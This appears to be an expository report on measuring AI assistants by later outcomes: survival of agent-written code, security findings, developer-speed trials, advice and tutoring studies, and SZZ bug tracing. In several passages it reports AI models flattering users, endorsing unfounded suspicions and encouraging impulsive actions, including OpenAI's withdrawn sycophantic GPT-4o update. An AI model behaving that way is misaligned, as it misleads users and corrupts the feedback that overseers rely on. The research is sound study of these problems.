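
A developer who commits code chooses to save it in the project's history, which is a stronger endorsement than leaving it alone for a few minutes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, assistants such as Claude Code that edit files and run commands themselves. The sessions come from more than 700 public projects whose developers chose to log their work with a tool from the company Entire and publish the records. The results below are from the second version of the data, from September 2026.

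To trace the code, the researchers replayed each agent's edits in order, marked every line it had written and compared the result with the commit. They could match lines to commits unambiguously in about 48% of sessions. In those sessions, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, or 65.4% excluding lines that an agent later rewrote itself.

Developers deleted most of the lost lines. The researchers read 100 of these deletions and found that in 92 the code had not come back in another form. The data omit sessions in which the developer threw away everything, so the true survival rate is probably lower. In the first version, from April 2026, only 44.3% of lines survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the mix of projects and agents also changed.

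Baumann and colleagues then compared sessions according to who had written the committed code:

| Author of the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that survived | Security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 25.0% | not applicable | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent together | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (at least 99% of lines) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

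Developers kept more of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, a practice often called vibe coding. But these commits introduced about 3.2 times as many security findings per line as joint work. Judging the sessions only by how much code developers kept would therefore have favored the kind with more security findings.

The researchers caution that higher survival may mean either that the agent's output suited the task better or that users checked it less. Users corrected the agent or objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts, however the code was written, so they were not entirely passive. But these responses don't show that users read the code, since someone can complain about a misplaced button without doing so.

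The findings come from Semgrep, which searches source code for known risky patterns without running it. This technique, static analysis, does not confirm that the code has failed or that anyone could attack it. A third of the findings came from a single rule, which flags automated project tasks that load outside code by a version label that the code's owner could later move to different code. That is a real weakness, but it may never cause harm. Even in vibe coding, there was only about one finding per 2,100 lines. The three kinds of session also involved different people and tasks, so the agent's larger role may not have caused the difference.

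Someone else often has to review committed code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI agents increased coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Extra work for colleagues therefore offset part of the programmer's gain, and the programmer's own reaction to the code would not reflect that work.

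AI agents also review code, and developers are more selective about their advice. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from humans. The adopted AI suggestions came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. Such increases can make code harder to maintain, though they are not faults in themselves.

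### Faults that stay in the project

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits in 6,299 public projects that Git records linked to one of five AI coding tools. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and counted an issue as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and together they introduced 484,366 issues. The researchers then looked for the same issues in the latest version of each project.

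Of the 464,900 trackable issues, 105,364 (22.7%) remained. The share varied little with age, at 22.8% for issues introduced more than nine months earlier and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If maintainers were steadily fixing issues, a smaller share of the older ones should have remained. Maintainers may fix most issues early or not at all, though the older and newer commits may also differ in other ways.

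An issue can survive because nobody has noticed it or because nobody thinks it is worth fixing. Of the issues the AI commits introduced, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never affect a user. 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% concerned security. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

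Some of the correctness issues were bound to cause failures when the code ran. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, the agent Devin added a function call that used an undefined variable named "cache". Any attempt to run that line would produce an error, but the code was accepted and committed, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

The most common issue is code that catches every kind of error, sometimes without reporting any of them, which may hide other failures. In the archiving program ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a routine that would silently ignore any problem with loading a file. The maintainers fixed it within hours. Where such code survives, users see fewer errors to report, like the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' example who never saw the failed installation. A lack of bug reports is then weaker evidence that the program works.

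The 22.7% figure is uncertain. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, 85.9% were real, and the automatic check for survival was right in 84.8% of cases. Judging by the reported error rates, the automatic check missed 9 of 48 surviving issues and wrongly counted 6 of 51 resolved ones as surviving. If it made errors at the same rates throughout the data, the true share would be closer to 16%.

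Liu and colleagues also counted an issue as resolved if someone had deleted the whole file, whether or not that person knew about the problem. They did not compare AI commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace in Git. The results therefore show that many flaws remain after code is accepted, but not that AI is worse than people in this respect.

### Felt speed and measured speed

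Cleaning up faulty code takes time, and a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers would notice if an assistant was slowing them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

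Before the trial, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would take an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with AI allowed, while the developers' estimate after the trial implied 48.

The developers were fairly good at judging time in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. Their reactions to individual pieces of code were more critical than their overall impression of the tool.

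The developers gave their final estimate after finishing the work, so it was a kind of hindsight rating. But they knew only how long each task had taken, not how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, and they would not have learned this by waiting longer. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have gained something they valued even though they lost time.

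The 2025 result applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with tools now well out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on a second trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

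The researchers think the true gains were probably larger, because the trial underrepresented the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

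Self-reports are easier to collect but hard to interpret. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the change in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they were thinking of the earlier gap between felt and measured speed.

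## Advice and teaching: ratings on the day and results weeks later

Advice about a job or a relationship doesn't leave the kind of records that software does, so researchers have to contact people again and ask what they did and how they are now. The answers mix later outcomes with hindsight ratings, and few people can tell how things would have gone with different advice.

### Following advice and feeling better

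The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial of this kind in July 2025 with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, depression and general well-being.

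The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, people spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, called for concrete suggestions and included the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked with the model about a hobby or interest. Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the follow-up, and no group lost noticeably more people than the others.

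At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no clear sign that they were more cautious when the stakes were higher. One immediate reaction did predict later behaviour: participants who said after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so.

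Following the advice is not the same as benefiting from it. The researchers combined the questionnaires into a single well-being score and measured how far each person's score had moved since before the conversation:

| Difference in well-being change (95% interval) | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
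| Followers compared with non-followers, personal advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers compared with non-followers, hobby chat | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem were doing slightly worse than people who had talked about a hobby. By the follow-up the difference had gone, which a comparison of mood on the day alone would have missed. Talking through a problem brought no lasting gain over talking about a hobby.

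In the second row, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. This isn't good evidence that the advice helped, because the same gap appeared in the hobby group, where the suggestions had nothing to do with anyone's problems. People who follow advice probably differ from people who ignore it. Suppose 50 out of 100 people are ready to change something in their lives and will improve by 2 points whatever the assistant tells them, while the other 50 won't improve at all. If 45 of the first 50 follow the advice and 25 of the second 50 do, the 70 followers will improve by 1.29 points on average and the 30 non-followers by 0.33, a gap of almost a point even though the advice had no effect.

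The timing also suggests that the advice is not the whole explanation. Participants who later reported following it had already improved more than the others right after the conversation, before they could act on it.

Hindsight ratings were misleading in the same way. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Followers answered about one point higher than non-followers on a five-point scale, and the gap was almost identical for personal advice (1.00) and hobby chat (0.98). Roughly 6–8% of participants had meaningfully worse depression or anxiety symptoms by the follow-up, but the rate was similar in every group, including the hobby group. Without that comparison, the worsening might have looked like harm from the advice.

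The trial may have missed some benefits. Someone who books a dental appointment or rewrites a CV has gained something, but a score based on sleep, mood and anxiety may not change. Every participant had a conversation, so the result can't show whether both kinds of chat helped a little or neither did. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. A separate model checked every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any flagged as possibly harmful. Such replies were rare (0.09% of messages on later review), but participants never saw them, so the trial can't show what harmful advice would have done.

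In some areas, researchers can judge a decision without waiting for its results, because experts can settle the right answer in advance. The University of Oxford describes a trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely problem and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. People who used a language model decided no better than people who relied on web searches or their own judgement, although the models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge.

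Users often didn't know which details the model needed, and its replies frequently mixed good and poor recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. Someone who picks the wrong recommendation has no reason to rate the reply badly until the illness gets worse. The participants were not ill, so the trial measured the quality of their decisions rather than their health.

### Harm that the user notices

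Ratings from real conversations with Claude suggest what difference it makes whether users find out that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm an unfounded suspicion that colleagues are spying on the user, call a partner "toxic" when the user asks for a judgment, or write every message the user sends to a romantic interest. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

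The researchers then calculated the share of thumbs-up ratings in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share was higher than average for conversations with at least a moderate risk, whether to beliefs, values or actions. The pattern held across subjects, so it didn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

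A smaller set of conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Other users had adopted false beliefs. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and had lost money or damaged their health. Their conversations still had an above-average share of thumbs-up, and most of these users continued to believe what they had been told.

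People in both groups had acted on a reply and suffered for it, but only those in the first group knew the reply had been a mistake. A later reaction can correct an earlier one only if the user notices the harm and connects it with the reply. The hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment had the same limit for customers who bought nothing. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help, because a user who breaks with a friend over an imagined plot may lose the person most likely to talk them out of it.

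The contrast comes partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from pleased users. The ratings therefore can't show how often harmed users notice the harm, though they do show that a thumbs-up reflects the user's view of events, even when that view is wrong.

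Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed any user who regretted a message but never returned to the same chat to say so. Rating is voluntary, so the sample may contain too many people with strong feelings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The classification was imperfect too. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk in conversations on four levels, from none to severe, and over 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's. But the threshold for flagging a conversation was between "mild" and "moderate", so an error of one level could change whether it was flagged.

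If a preference model learned to copy ratings like these, training would favour the risky replies. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They created 360 prompts likely to draw out risky replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. As the samples grew, the share of risky replies among those picks should have risen if the model scored such replies higher and fallen if it scored them lower, but it barely changed. This preference model had apparently not learned the users' preference for risky replies, but training with it would not have made the assistant give fewer of them either.

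### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after using thumbs ratings directly in training. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

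OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including different handling of memory, newer data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

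A calculation with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a candid reply and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward counts for a quarter as much as the main one, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.925 to 0.825. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid reply.

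Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the old version on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. All of these depend on what users like at the time, so they had the same weakness as the reward they were supposed to check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

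User feedback also helped expose the problem, as part of the evidence OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Immediate reactions can therefore reveal failures that annoy people, even when they are a poor guide to replies people enjoy.

The episode is weaker evidence about harm. OpenAI published no figures, did not separate the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes, and did not report what happened to people who acted on the flattering advice. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery or come to regret acting on it, but it would do little for the Claude users who had adopted false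 beliefs and were still pleased with them.

### Flattery and other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattering advice affects people in a quarrel. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

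Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other, over eight turns of conversation. Participants gave their answers on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed them, compared with the critical ones:

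| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In each experiment, people rated the endorsing reply higher and were more inclined to return to the assistant with similar questions, but they became less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

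In the second experiment, each reply carried a label attributing it to a human or an AI. Participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher when they believed a human had written it, but the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Thinking less of a reply because it came from an AI did not measurably reduce its influence on them.

It is harder to say how much of the effect came from flattery, because the comparison was with a critical reply. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise while endorsement changed little. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. They also measured only intentions, stated within minutes, and nobody checked whether the quarrels ended. Nor is an apology always in a user's informed interest. The forum's verdict provides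 some standard for the imagined conflicts, but the participants' own conflicts had no such verdict, and some of those participants may have been in the right.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts after a single conversation. Those who had talked with the flattering assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that part of the effect they found came from comparing flattery with criticism.

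In their main three-week experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant at all. Those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it every other day. Session after session, users of the flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt better understood than users of the other assistants did.

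But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral assistant did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The drop was linked to how closely the assistant matched friends and family in making users feel understood. The researchers' analysis therefore suggests that the assistant had raised users' standards for friends and family.

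The difference is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Social satisfaction is also a rating, so it could have fallen because friends became less supportive or because users came to expect more of them. Either way, ratings of the assistant would not have shown this, because the change concerned other people. In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They most often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

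A user's return is likewise weak evidence that an assistant has served them well. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Only people who had wanted the AI rated its support above a human's. Nearly everyone who rates a real product has chosen to use it, so the ratings are poor evidence of how well it would serve people who would have preferred a friend.

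Even so, a conversation with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people had a short daily conversation with an AI. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. A developer who saw only that these users kept returning would not know whether the assistant had helped them or changed their preferences.

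Ratings can also shift with familiarity. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Some used a version with access to their earlier conversations or survey answers, and others used one without personal information. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close the model seemed more than access to personal information did. A rating on the fifth day doesn't necessarily reflect hindsight, because the user may still not know how the first day's advice worked out.

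### Practice scores, exam scores and the sense of having learned

Teaching is easier to study because an exam gives an outcome that doesn't depend on the student's opinion. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising mathematics. One group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without any help.

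Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Bastani's business school, reports that the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the group without AI during practice but 17% lower in the exam. The GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher than the group without AI in practice and about the same in the exam. These percentages are relative, so if the group without AI had scored 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30.

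The practice score reflects what the student and the assistant can do together. It rises when the assistant supplies an answer, whether or not the student understands it. The two scores diverged because students no longer had the assistant during the exam. A long delay can't explain the difference, because the exam came in the same session. That timing also means the exam didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

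Students overrated both versions. The Hechinger Report describes surveys in which GPT Base users did not think they had learned less, although they had, and GPT Tutor users wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the test. Like the programmers who believed AI had sped them up, the students could not observe how they would have done without it.

Still, the students' impressions ranked the two assistants correctly, even though both groups overestimated the benefit. GPT Tutor users felt it had helped when it had made no difference, and GPT Base users felt it had made no difference when it had harmed their results. A school could have used these impressions to choose the better assistant, but it would have been wrong to expect GPT Tutor to improve exam results.

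The student's goal determines which score matters more. One of the researchers, Sungu, told PsyPost that students tend to use ordinary AI tools to get homework done rather than to learn. The higher practice score benefits a student who only wants to finish an assignment. A student practising to pass the exam would want to know that GPT Base was likely to lower their result, and might then prefer hints to answers.

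Students can also be more satisfied for a good reason that exams don't measure, such as saving time. At UMass Amherst, Christian Rojas and two colleagues compared a class that was allowed to use AI with one that wasn't. They found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades, but the students allowed to use AI were consistently more satisfied and spent less time outside the classroom on homework and exam preparation. If they learned as much in fewer hours, they were right to be pleased.

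## Tracing a software failure back to the answer that caused it

The studies of advice and teaching compared groups of people because no record linked a particular reply to a particular result. Software comes closer to having such a record, which makes code the easiest case for attribution, although it is still not easy. Git stores every commit with its author, its date and the lines it added or removed, so when a program fails, a researcher can start from the faulty line and look up where it came from.

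### Running SZZ on the invoice bug

The standard method, SZZ, takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who described it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* in 2005. They linked the change histories of two large projects, Mozilla and Eclipse, to databases of bug reports. The method starts from a repair and works backward. Suppose the wholesaler's project has this history:

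| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Commit A adds the assistant's function, including a line that rounds the tax on each item |
| 10 | Commit B, typed by the owner, adds a discount on a separate line |
| 21 | The owner finds the wrong tax total and files bug report 12 |
| 22 | Commit D, "Fix bug 12", replaces the rounding line and rounds the total instead |

SZZ then takes four steps:

1. Find the fix. The message of commit D mentions bug report 12, so D counts as a bug-fixing commit.
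2. Take the old lines that the fix deleted or changed. Here there is only one, the line that rounds the tax on each item.
3. Find the commit that last touched those lines. Git's "blame" command lists the latest commit to change each line of a file. For the version just before D, it gives A for the rounding line.
4. Discard commits made after the bug report, since they can't have caused the bug. A came three weeks earlier, so it stays.

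The result is A, the commit with the assistant's function. If the fault had instead been a discount subtracted at the wrong point, the fix would have changed the discount line, and step 3 would have led to B, the owner's edit.

However, SZZ only identifies the commit, which can contain code from several replies as well as code the owner typed. Git doesn't store the conversation, so tracing the code to a particular reply requires a log of the assistant's edits. SWE-chat has such logs, but researchers could match lines to commits in only about half of its sessions.

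### When a later edit hides the origin

Suppose that on day 15 the owner runs a code formatter, and commit C changes the indentation of every line. Blame now returns C for the rounding line instead of the assistant's commit. Conversely, if an assistant reformats a file that a person wrote, SZZ may attribute that person's old bugs to the assistant.

Later versions of SZZ are meant to skip changes that don't affect what a program does. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) lists filters for formatting, merges and refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). The refactoring filters exist only for Java.

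Another remedy is to trace tokens, the individual names, numbers and symbols in the code, instead of whole lines. Tracing tokens ignores changes of layout. Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, tested it on 279 small artificial histories for which they had set the right answer in advance. It corrected 31 answers that SZZ got wrong when tracing lines, but it got 23 wrong that had been right. In one of those 23, the fix reversed the meaning of "return locked" by inserting one symbol to make it "return !locked". SZZ can trace the old line that this fix replaced, but it has no token to trace because the fix deleted none.

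Searching further back can also produce wrong answers. One tool gave the right answer in 156 of the histories when it stopped at the latest change to each line, but in only 28 when it followed each line two steps further. The deeper search found more of the commits that had caused failures, but it also returned commits that hadn't, and nearly all of the tests required an exact answer. For the invoice, it would return both C and A, and someone would still have to choose between them.

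Sometimes two commits are responsible for a failure. In one of the histories, an early commit added half of a faulty condition and a later commit added the other half on the same line. Running blame on that line shows only the later commit.

### When the fault is a missing line

Suppose instead that the rounding is correct but the function charges tax to customers who are exempt from it. The owner fixes this by inserting a check. The fix deletes no lines, so step 2 produces an empty list and SZZ reports no commit.

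Since 2013, Linux kernel developers have labelled their fixes with the commit that introduced the bug, which gave Lyu and colleagues 76,046 pairs to test SZZ on. In about 17.5% of them, the missing lines made SZZ unusable. Over 13% of the bug-introducing commits shared no file with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant used in several files and needed to add a unit conversion to each, but overlooked one, so the fault was in a file that the commit had never touched.

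Across all the pairs, the six versions of SZZ that Lyu and colleagues tested had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60, so roughly half of the commits they reported were wrong, and they missed roughly half of the right ones. Recall was lower than in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test that also relied on developers who had named the commit that introduced the bug, but drew on many projects.

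Such errors can bias a comparison between assistants. Suppose two assistants each cause 100 bugs, including 10 omissions by the first and 40 by the second. If SZZ misses the omissions but traces every other bug, it will attribute 90 bugs to the first assistant and 60 to the second. Training on those counts would reward an assistant for leaving things out.

Language models can now do some of this tracing. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent that first examines the commits SZZ identifies. If none fits, it does a binary search of the file's history. It reads the middle version, judges whether the bug is already there, and continues in the earlier half if it is or the later half if it isn't. This takes about six readings for 64 versions, as long as the bug stays in the code once it has appeared. An agent could find the missing exemption this way,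 because it can check whether a version taxes exempt customers even though no single line specifies this.

*AgentSZZ* (2026), which also lets an agent explore the project, estimates that blame alone can't find nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits. It improved recall by up to 300% for causes in other files and up to 60% for cases with missing lines. These are relative gains, and recall in such cases started low.

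### When the request was mistaken

Suppose the owner had misread the tax rules and told the assistant to round each line. The assistant did so, the month's total came out wrong, and the owner corrected the line of code. SZZ still returns commit A. That commit did introduce the line of code, but the mistake was in the owner's instruction, which Git never recorded.

The result is the same if the tax authority changed its rule during the month. The function was right when the owner committed it, so no commit introduced the fault. But the repair still replaces an old line, and tracing that line leads to the commit that added it. Higo and colleagues give "no commit" as the right answer for only 2 of their 279 histories, and they warn that their answers aren't claims about what causes real bugs.

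To decide whether a reply was at fault, an investigator needs to know where the faulty line came from, what was said in the conversation and which rules were in force at the time, and needs some idea of what would have happened with a different reply.

### Working forward from the merge

A researcher can also start with the assistant's code and look for faults that follow. Liu and colleagues did this by running static analysis before and after each AI commit. In one of their examples, from Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer repaired it three weeks later by adding the definition. A backward search with SZZ would have missed the cause, because the repair only added text and left no earlier line to trace. The maintainer's commit also fixed another bug, so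 SZZ could have traced any line deleted for that fix to an unrelated change.

But static analysis finds only the kinds of fault it has rules for. It would probably not flag the invoice function, because rounding each line is valid code.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked instead for later fixes to merged pull requests. A candidate fix had to reach the same project within 30 days, carry the label "fix" and change at least one of the same files, excluding files that change constantly, such as change logs. Two people judged 50 of the pairs, each made up of a pull request and a candidate fix, and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the rest, more than 4,700 pairs. One of the researchers checked a sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes.

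The team applied the same procedure to people's pull requests. Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's led to a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The procedure gives better evidence about faults than a count of later edits, because the two people or the model judged whether each candidate repaired the original change. It can also include fixes that only add code. But it misses faults that appear after a month, are repaired in a different file or are never repaired. The difference rests on only 74 fixes to agents' work and 95 to people's.

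### How long merged code lasts

Most merged code never receives a verified fix, so researchers often measure how long each line stays unchanged, which gives them more data. They borrow survival analysis from medicine, where it describes how long patients live after treatment. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues measure a line's survival from when its pull request merges into the main code until the first later commit that changes or deletes the line.

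Many lines were still unchanged on 31 December 2025, the last day of observation. Their survival times are censored, which means the researchers know only that each line lasted at least until then. It would be wrong to count these lines as permanent or to drop them.

Suppose 100 lines merge on various dates and 10 of them change when they are 30 days old. Another 40 are unchanged and 60 days old when the study ends, so their later history is unknown, or censored. Of the remaining 50, 5 change at 90 days. Counting the censored lines as permanent gives a modification rate of 15%, and dropping them gives 15 out of 60, or 25%. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the share of lines still under observation that survive each age at which changes occur, then multiplies those shares. Here the result is 90/100 × 45/50 = 0.81, so an estimated 19% of lines change within 90 days.

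To compare agents with people, the researchers estimate a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that if 10 in 10,000 human lines that have not yet changed are changed on a given day, 8 in 10,000 such agent lines are. A ratio below 1 means that agents' code tends to last longer. Some projects rewrite their code constantly and others hardly touch it, so the main analysis compares each line only with lines from the same project.

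Like retention over a few minutes, the survival of code over months doesn't measure correctness directly, because developers may change code that has no defect and leave poor code in place.

Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects. When each pull request counted equally, agents' lines lasted longer than people's lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93). By the end of 2025, 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's lines had changed. When each line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference.

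Their example shows why the weighting matters so much. A project merges 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. As a result, 91% of the lines have changed (10,000 of 10,990), but only 1% of the pull requests have. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly describes one large contribution. The second is a better measure of how a typical contribution fares.

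The advantage for agents also took time to appear. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days and 0.65 after 90 days, so a developer who checked only the first two weeks would have seen no difference. The later gap may partly reflect timing, because most of the agents' pull requests merged later in the year than people's. When the researchers compared only code from the same project and month, the ratio for agents other than Devin was 0.96, although few projects had enough code for that comparison.

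### Who wrote the lines

These comparisons depend on labels that say whether an agent or a person wrote a pull request. The labels come from clues such as the name of the account or a line in the description. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that carried an agent's label and decided who had made the substantive changes:

| Who made the substantive changes | Share of pull requests |
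|---|---|
| Only the agent | 67.1% |
| Both the agent and a person | 21.8% |
| Only a person | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 4.9% |

The label is accurate enough to compare large groups. Removing the pull requests that the audit found to be human work moved the hazard ratio only from 0.83 to 0.84. The label is less reliable for a single failure. If SZZ traces a bug to a pull request labelled as an agent's, there is a fair chance that a person wrote at least some of its code, possibly including the faulty line.

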